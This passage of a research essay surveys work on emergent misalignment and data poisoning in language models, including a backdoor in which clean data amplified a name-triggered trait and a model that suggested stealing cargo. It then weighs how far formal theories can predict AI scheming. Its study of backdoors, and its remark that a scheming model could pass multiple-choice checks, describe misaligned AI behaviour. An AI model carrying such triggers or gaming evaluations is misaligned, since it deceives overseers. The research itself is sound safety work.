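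Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the broad solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability (cited in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). These measures are related to the older arguments about efficient circuits and flat minima, so ideas from simpler networks may help explain this case, though nobody had used them to predict it.

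Zhang and colleagues tried to reach the narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then searched for pairs of runs in which one fitted the advice at least as well as the other but behaved better elsewhere. The differences they found were small, and shrank as they tested the models on more questions. They also used the original model's internal response to each question to predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. These predictions accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions.

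What a model already knows also seems to affect how far misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compared several tasks in an artificial data set that covered five subjects. When a model was fine-tuned on bad answers from one subject, misalignment spread further to the other subjects on tasks that the well-behaved model had learned well.

### Clean data that creates a backdoor

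Mixing bad data with plenty of good data can fail to prevent such effects. Evans's team trained a model on recipes in which the seafood dishes contained something harmful and the rest were normal. The model behaved well unless a question mentioned the sea. When asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo.

In that case, the good data only limited where the bad behaviour appeared. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where the bad data had almost no effect until they added good data. They told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these poisoned lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then fine-tuned a new copy on the same lists plus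 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. This copy answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English.

More training doesn't explain the result, because the poisoned lists alone had no effect after the same number of training steps. Even 100,000 poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4 per cent of the time. Unrelated clean data didn't work, and neither did lists without the names.

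Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, an old statistical method that fits a straight-line rule while penalising large coefficients. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can connect German with either. The task takes up more of the prompt and answer, so connecting German with the task requires a smaller change. Ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers, so the German never appears. The clean lists show that the task doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. For $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that the copy shows when it sees the name is

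$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

The coefficient $a$ measures how strongly the penalty resists connecting the trait with the task, $c$ measures how strongly it resists connecting the trait with the name, and $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The table uses $q=1$ and Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$.

| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | $L$ from the formula | German answers to Michael |
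|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 | 72.0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 0.81 | 58.7% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0% |

The formula matches the pattern, but it implies that poisoned data alone can never have much effect. However, a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones. The formula also ignores the optimiser, and the effect on Gemma disappeared with plain SGD instead of a variant of Adam.

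The effect isn't limited to German or to language models. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. It then classified 9.8 per cent of other digits with the patch as a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5 per cent. They also trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, under an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. With only these examples, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned. When four-fifths of the data was good answers under a normal instruction, the figure was 15.7 per cent.

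Fine-tuning on clean data strengthened the backdoor, whereas researchers had expected it to weaken the backdoor or leave it unchanged. In 1972 Rescorla and Wagner published a model of how animals learn from two signals that occur together. In their model, presenting one signal without the outcome lets the animal connect the outcome with the other signal. Someone applying this model to fine-tuning could have predicted that the backdoor would strengthen, but not by how much or how the effect would depend on the optimiser.

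### Forecasting what fine-tuning will teach

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone can make such predictions. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 data sets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. A forecaster sees the data and a description of the model, then estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make a particular failure clearly more common.

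Each forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast, and models asked about their own fine-tuning scored 0.448.

A more structured method scored 0.801. One language model inspects the data and rates how coherently the data pushes towards each failure. A simple statistical formula combines that rating with the strongest push towards any failure, how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments, and how often the original model gave the bad answer. The formula relies almost entirely on the strongest push, which fits the finding that narrow bad data tends to have broad effects. Chen and colleagues fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new data sets.

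The method is still far from reliable. Chen and colleagues also measured the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The method scored 0.134, where lower is better. About 22 per cent of the failures in the test appeared, so always forecasting 22 per cent would score about 0.17. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

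These forecasts are based on past experiments and a reading of the data, with no theory of how a network stores a goal. They cover only supervised fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples. The multiple-choice questions could miss a backdoor like Clarke and colleagues' unless they happened to include the cue. A capable scheming model could choose the acceptable answer every time, and the benchmark would then record no failure to predict.

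## When is a wrong model better than no model?

Chen and colleagues graded forecasts by their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. The score also gives a simple way to work out when an unreliable theory is worth using.

Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer and we have no reason to favour either. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, and lower scores are better. Now suppose a theory predicts one of the answers, and its predictions are right 60 per cent of the time. If we give its prediction a probability of $q$, our expected score is

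$$0.6(1-q)^2+0.4q^2.$$

The score is 0.24 when $q$ is 60 per cent, slightly better than having no theory, but about 0.36 when $q$ is 95 per cent, which is much worse.

For a theory that is right with probability $p$, the expected score is $p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$. The second term penalises trusting the theory too much or too little. If $p$ is above one half, the theory helps only when $q$ lies between 0.5 and $2p-0.5$.

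| How often the theory is right | Score with the right amount of trust | Theory helps if trusted below | Score if trusted at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.248 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 60% | 0.240 | 70% | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 90% | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.160 | no limit | 0.18 |

Trusting a theory too little does less harm than trusting it too much. Someone who treats a theory that is right 60 per cent of the time as if it were right only 55 per cent of the time still gets three-quarters of the possible benefit.

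Much of the dispute between Hubinger and Belrose is about $q$. Hubinger, who compared a formalism to a proof-checker, expects people to remember that the assumptions could be wrong. Belrose and Turner expect the notation to make people trust the conclusions too much, which would push $q$ above the limit. In Eriksson's experiment, an irrelevant equation raised ratings of research by about five points out of 100. Ratings of quality aren't probabilities, but suppose an equation raised trust by the same amount. A theory that is right 60 per cent of the time would still help, but one that is right 52 per cent of the time would do harm, because the extra five points would take trust above its limit of 54 per cent.

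Nobody knows $p$ for predictions about AI systems' goals that come from the universal prior, because nobody has a set of them to score.

People who give up a formal theory also rarely forecast 50 per cent, because they still have experiments, experience and hunches. If these would lead them to forecast 55 per cent, the theory that is right 60 per cent of the time helps only if they give its predictions a probability between 55 and 65 per cent. The better their judgement is without a theory, the more accurately they must judge a theory's reliability for it to help.

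### Small errors in a model

People who use an idealised model know it is wrong but hope it is close enough. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, described this hope among physicists who had moved into biology. He argued that no manageable model can be as general, realistic and precise as we would like, so researchers give up one of the three. Many fishery biologists gave up generality, measuring what mattered for one species and making precise short-term predictions. The physicists gave up realism, using general equations for predators and prey that left out time lags. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only the direction of a difference, for instance between tropical and temperate species.

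Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins that generality, realism and precision can't always vary independently, though *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) defends him. The universal prior resembles the physicists' equations in Levins's account, because it is general and precise but describes a process that no network goes through.

The physicists expected small departures from reality to cause only small errors in their conclusions. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, gave an example where this fails. An apprentice forecasts the number of fish in a pond. Let $r$ be the density of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. The apprentice believes that each week $r$ changes to $4r(1-r)$, but the true rule is

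$$r\;\to\;0.9\cdot 4r(1-r)+0.1\cdot\tfrac{16}{5}\,r\,(1-2r^2+r^3).$$

From the same starting density, the two rules' predictions differ by at most 0.005 after one week. If $r$ starts at 0.3, the apprentice's rule gives 0.840 and the true rule gives 0.837. But each week's error carries into the next week's calculation, and after eight weeks the rules give 0.45 and 0.35.

The apprentice can't measure the density of fish exactly, so he starts from 1,024 possible densities and calculates the probability that the later density will fall in each of 32 ranges. This works well for someone who knows the true rule, because the probabilities reflect the uncertainty in the measurements. With the apprentice's rule, the probabilities are about right after four weeks but barely overlap with the correct ones after eight. When Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation from 2,048 starting points, the eight-week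 forecasts agreed with the correct ones in about a quarter of cases and were seriously misleading in almost half.

They then imagined that the apprentice opened a casino and set its odds from the four-week forecasts, which had looked accurate. Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each. Every round, each bet a tenth of his money on outcomes to which the casino gave a certain range of probabilities, such as between 1/16 and 1/8. The gamblers knew nothing the casino didn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their starting money. In 2,048 further simulations, the casino began with £1,000,000. It usually went bust within a few rounds and never lasted more than about 40.

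Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Frigg and colleagues cited theorems showing that many systems are sensitive to small changes in their equations, but said the step from this sensitivity to bad probability forecasts rests on "plausibility assumptions", not rigorous proof. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) accepts that small errors in a model sometimes ruin its forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does, but questions how common this is. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith reply that such criticisms fail. Their claim is conditional: if a model's behaviour is unstable in this way, an error in its structure limits the forecasts it can support.

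Arguments from description length are sensitive to small errors because they involve large exponents. Suppose the last 1,000 bits of a deceptive objective can take any value, and each such objective is 990 bits longer than the aligned one. If every extra bit halves an objective's probability, the deceptive objectives are together $2^{1000-990}$, or about 1,000, times as probable as the aligned one. Now suppose each extra bit divides the probability by $2^{1.02}$ instead of 2. The exponent becomes $1000-1.02\times 990$, which is about −10, and the aligned objective is about 900 times as probable as all the deceptive ones together. These lengths are invented, but the example shows that a 2 per cent error in the exponent can reverse a very confident conclusion. Hubinger's view that most adjustments to the prior would leave the conclusion about deception unchanged therefore needs checking for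 each adjustment, even a small one.

Frigg and colleagues think an imperfect model can help people understand a process even when its numerical forecasts are bad. This fits Hubinger's more modest use of the universal prior, to find mistakes in other arguments, better than it fits any estimate of how likely scheming is.

### Results that several false models share

Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that make different simplifications. If the models agree on a result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins called such a result a robust theorem.

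One of Levins's examples was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He first derived it from a model with two distinct environments, then from one with a continuous range. Both models assumed that species evolve towards whatever is best for them, and both ignored genetics. He therefore built a third model with an explicit gene, and it gave a similar result.

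Levins also described a result that looked robust but wasn't. Biologists often used the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{r\,x\,(K-x)}{K}$$

for a population of size $x$, where $r$ is its natural growth rate and $K$ the number that the environment can support. The equation implies that faster-growing species have smaller populations on average, and a quite different model of many predators and prey, with no $K$ in it, implied the same. But in both models a high $r$ also made an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had intended when they defined $r$.

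The result reverses if outside predators remove a constant share $p$ of the population, which then settles at $K(1-p/r)$. If $K$ is 1,000 and $p$ is 0.1, a species with a growth rate $r$ of 0.2 settles at 500 and one with a rate of 0.5 settles at 800.

Two models can look very different and still share the assumption that produces the result. Levins looked for what his models had in common and built another without it. Someone could do the same for deceptive alignment. Hubinger's two accounts of training differ in how much the path of training matters, but his argument about simple goals assumes that a network has a distinct objective. It would be useful to build a third model that represents a network as a collection of habits, as Belrose and Pope do, and work out whether anything like scheming still follows. If it did, agreement among the three models would be much better evidence for scheming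 than agreement between Hubinger's two.

### Crude formulas and expert judgement

A model can be obviously wrong and still beat the informal judgement of experts. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared people's predictions with very crude formulas. One formula predicts how well a student will do by putting test scores, past grades and other measures on a common scale and adding them with equal weights, although nobody believes they are equally important. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes, where 1 is perfect.

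| What people predicted | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teaching staff | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

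Equal weights predicted better than the average judge every time. They also predicted better than fitted weights in three of the four comparisons, because fitting weights reliably takes about 15 or 20 cases per measure. Even random weights with the right signs did at least as well as the average judge in all five studies. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies comparing experts with formulas and other mechanical methods, many less crude than these. On average the mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts, who did substantially better in at most 16 per cent of the studies.

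These results count against a general rule that an obviously incorrect model is worse than none. But Dawes's formulas relied on experts to choose the measures and to know whether each one raises or lowers the outcome. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did.

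Getting the sign of a weight right matters more than getting its size right. Suppose the outcome is $x+2y$, where $x$ and $y$ are uncorrelated measures on the same scale. The formula $2x+y$ has weights of the wrong size but still correlates 0.80 with the outcome, whereas changing it to $2x-y$, which gets one sign wrong, reduces the correlation to zero.

People learn the signs of a formula's weights, and whether the formula works at all, by comparing predictions with outcomes. Dawes suggested equal weights even where nobody can measure the outcome, such as an applicant's success over a whole career. Some people thought long-term outcomes might give different results, but Dawes answered that there was no reason to expect this and that nobody had produced an example. That is a fair answer about students, because psychologists had 25 years of studies of similar predictions, but there are no similar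 studies of scheming.

Dawes's method wouldn't settle the question about scheming even if everyone agreed on the signs. His formulas rank many cases, and the weights hardly change the order if most measures point the same way. The question about scheming concerns one outcome, and the arguments from simplicity and speed point in opposite directions, so the answer depends on the weights.

### Estimates that allow for revision

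Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe something they can't prove. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed formalising this kind of reasoning. They wanted an algorithm that takes a precisely defined quantity and a list of heuristic arguments about it, and returns the best estimate given those arguments. Unlike the conclusion of a proof, the estimate could change when a new argument is added. The basic rule is to treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection.

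Number theorists use this rule to estimate how many pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near $n$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln n$. If $n$ and $n+2$ were independent, both would be prime with probability about $1/(\ln n)^2$, which gives about 6,250 pairs below one million. But $n+2$ is odd whenever $n$ is, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 then lowers it by a quarter, because a random number has a two-thirds chance of not being a multiple of 3, but $n+2$ has only a one-half chance when $n$ is a prime above 3.

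| Connections included | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,490 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,780 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 8,250 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within 1 per cent of the truth, although it hasn't been proved. The first correction was valid but made the estimate much worse, so someone who presented only that correction would have misled people without saying anything false. A method of this kind needs some protection against the selective use of arguments.

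Christiano, Neyman and Xu hoped to apply the idea to neural networks. Researchers might analyse a network's weights to estimate how often it would do something disastrous, even if such behaviour is too rare to show up in tests. In 2022 the three had partial methods for simple calculations, but no general algorithm that met their requirements.

Their proposal would give both sides of the argument about scheming something they wanted, because it would be formal enough to satisfy Hubinger and would start from the actual network, as Belrose asked. The default assumption of independence resembles the principle of indifference and can be just as wrong. But there would be agreed rules for correcting it when someone finds a connection, whereas Carlsmith's hazy argument has no rule for how much the evidence on overfitting should lower the probability of scheming.

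### When a stated assumption turns out to be false

Computer science recently lost several assumptions that researchers had built a lot of theory on. One concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. A stronger version, SETH, concerns conditions with more variables.

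In October 2026 OpenAI refuted both with an algorithm that needs about

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so for large enough problems it is below $cn$ whatever $c$ is. Anthropic published its own refutation, and by late November there was an even simpler one, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes.

Researchers had used ETH and SETH to argue that many other problems are hard. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives several examples. One is finding $k$ points in a network that are all connected to one another, where ETH would imply that the obvious method is essentially the best possible. Fortnow points out that these conclusions could still be true, but ETH and SETH no longer support them.

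The affected results were easy to identify because the theorems were stated with their assumptions. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk studied edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string of letters into another. They proved that no algorithm could be much faster than the standard one "unless SETH is false", and they included that condition in their paper's title. Quanta Magazine (2015) reported the condition, but the *Boston Globe* left it out of its headline, "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution That Doesn't Exist". The theorem is still true after the refutation of SETH, but it no longer supports the headline.

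Moshe Vardi, the editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, criticised that headline in 2016. He warned of a "moral hazard", in which people who get used to making assumptions find it easier to make stronger ones. He would rather have bet that researchers would discover faster algorithms than that they would prove none exist. Fortnow replied in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but that researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon; SETH lasted another ten years.

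New algorithms disproved two other popular assumptions in the same month. One was that deciding whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero, a problem called 3SUM, requires about $n^2$ steps. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of $n$ points in a network requires about $n^3$ steps. The new algorithms take about $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$ steps. For a million numbers, the improvement for 3SUM is only about 1 per cent, even ignoring overhead.

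Here the theory remained useful after its assumption failed. Researchers had shown that 15 to 20 other problems are equivalent to 3SUM, meaning that a substantially faster algorithm for one gives a faster algorithm for all. They had used these equivalences to argue that all the problems were hard, but can now use them to find faster algorithms. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) used known connections of this kind to refute several other hypotheses.

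Bill Gasarch, who shares the blog with Fortnow, had drafted a defence of these assumptions two years earlier. He published it after they were disproved, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He had defended them partly because many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. Of four favourite assumptions that were now settled, only one was true.

That record makes such judgements look worse than they are. Researchers lack the tools to prove that most problems are hard, so an assumption like ETH is far more likely to be settled by a faster algorithm than by a proof that none exists. The new algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths came from the same method, so those two failures aren't independent. Still, expert consensus did not make the assumptions safe.

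Arguments about AI systems' goals would benefit from equally explicit assumptions. If researchers measured how strongly SGD favours short descriptions, they could see which arguments had assumed a different strength.

AI has also made proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, though according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) its AI solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it attempted. Researchers may soon be able to prove theorems like Turner's about power-seeking under dozens of different assumptions and see which conclusions still hold, as Levins recommended.

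But easier proofs don't make the assumptions fit real networks any better. ETH was a mathematical claim about all possible algorithms, so a proof could refute it. The claim that SGD halves a goal's probability for every extra bit is about what happens when engineers train networks, so researchers can test it only by measuring those networks.
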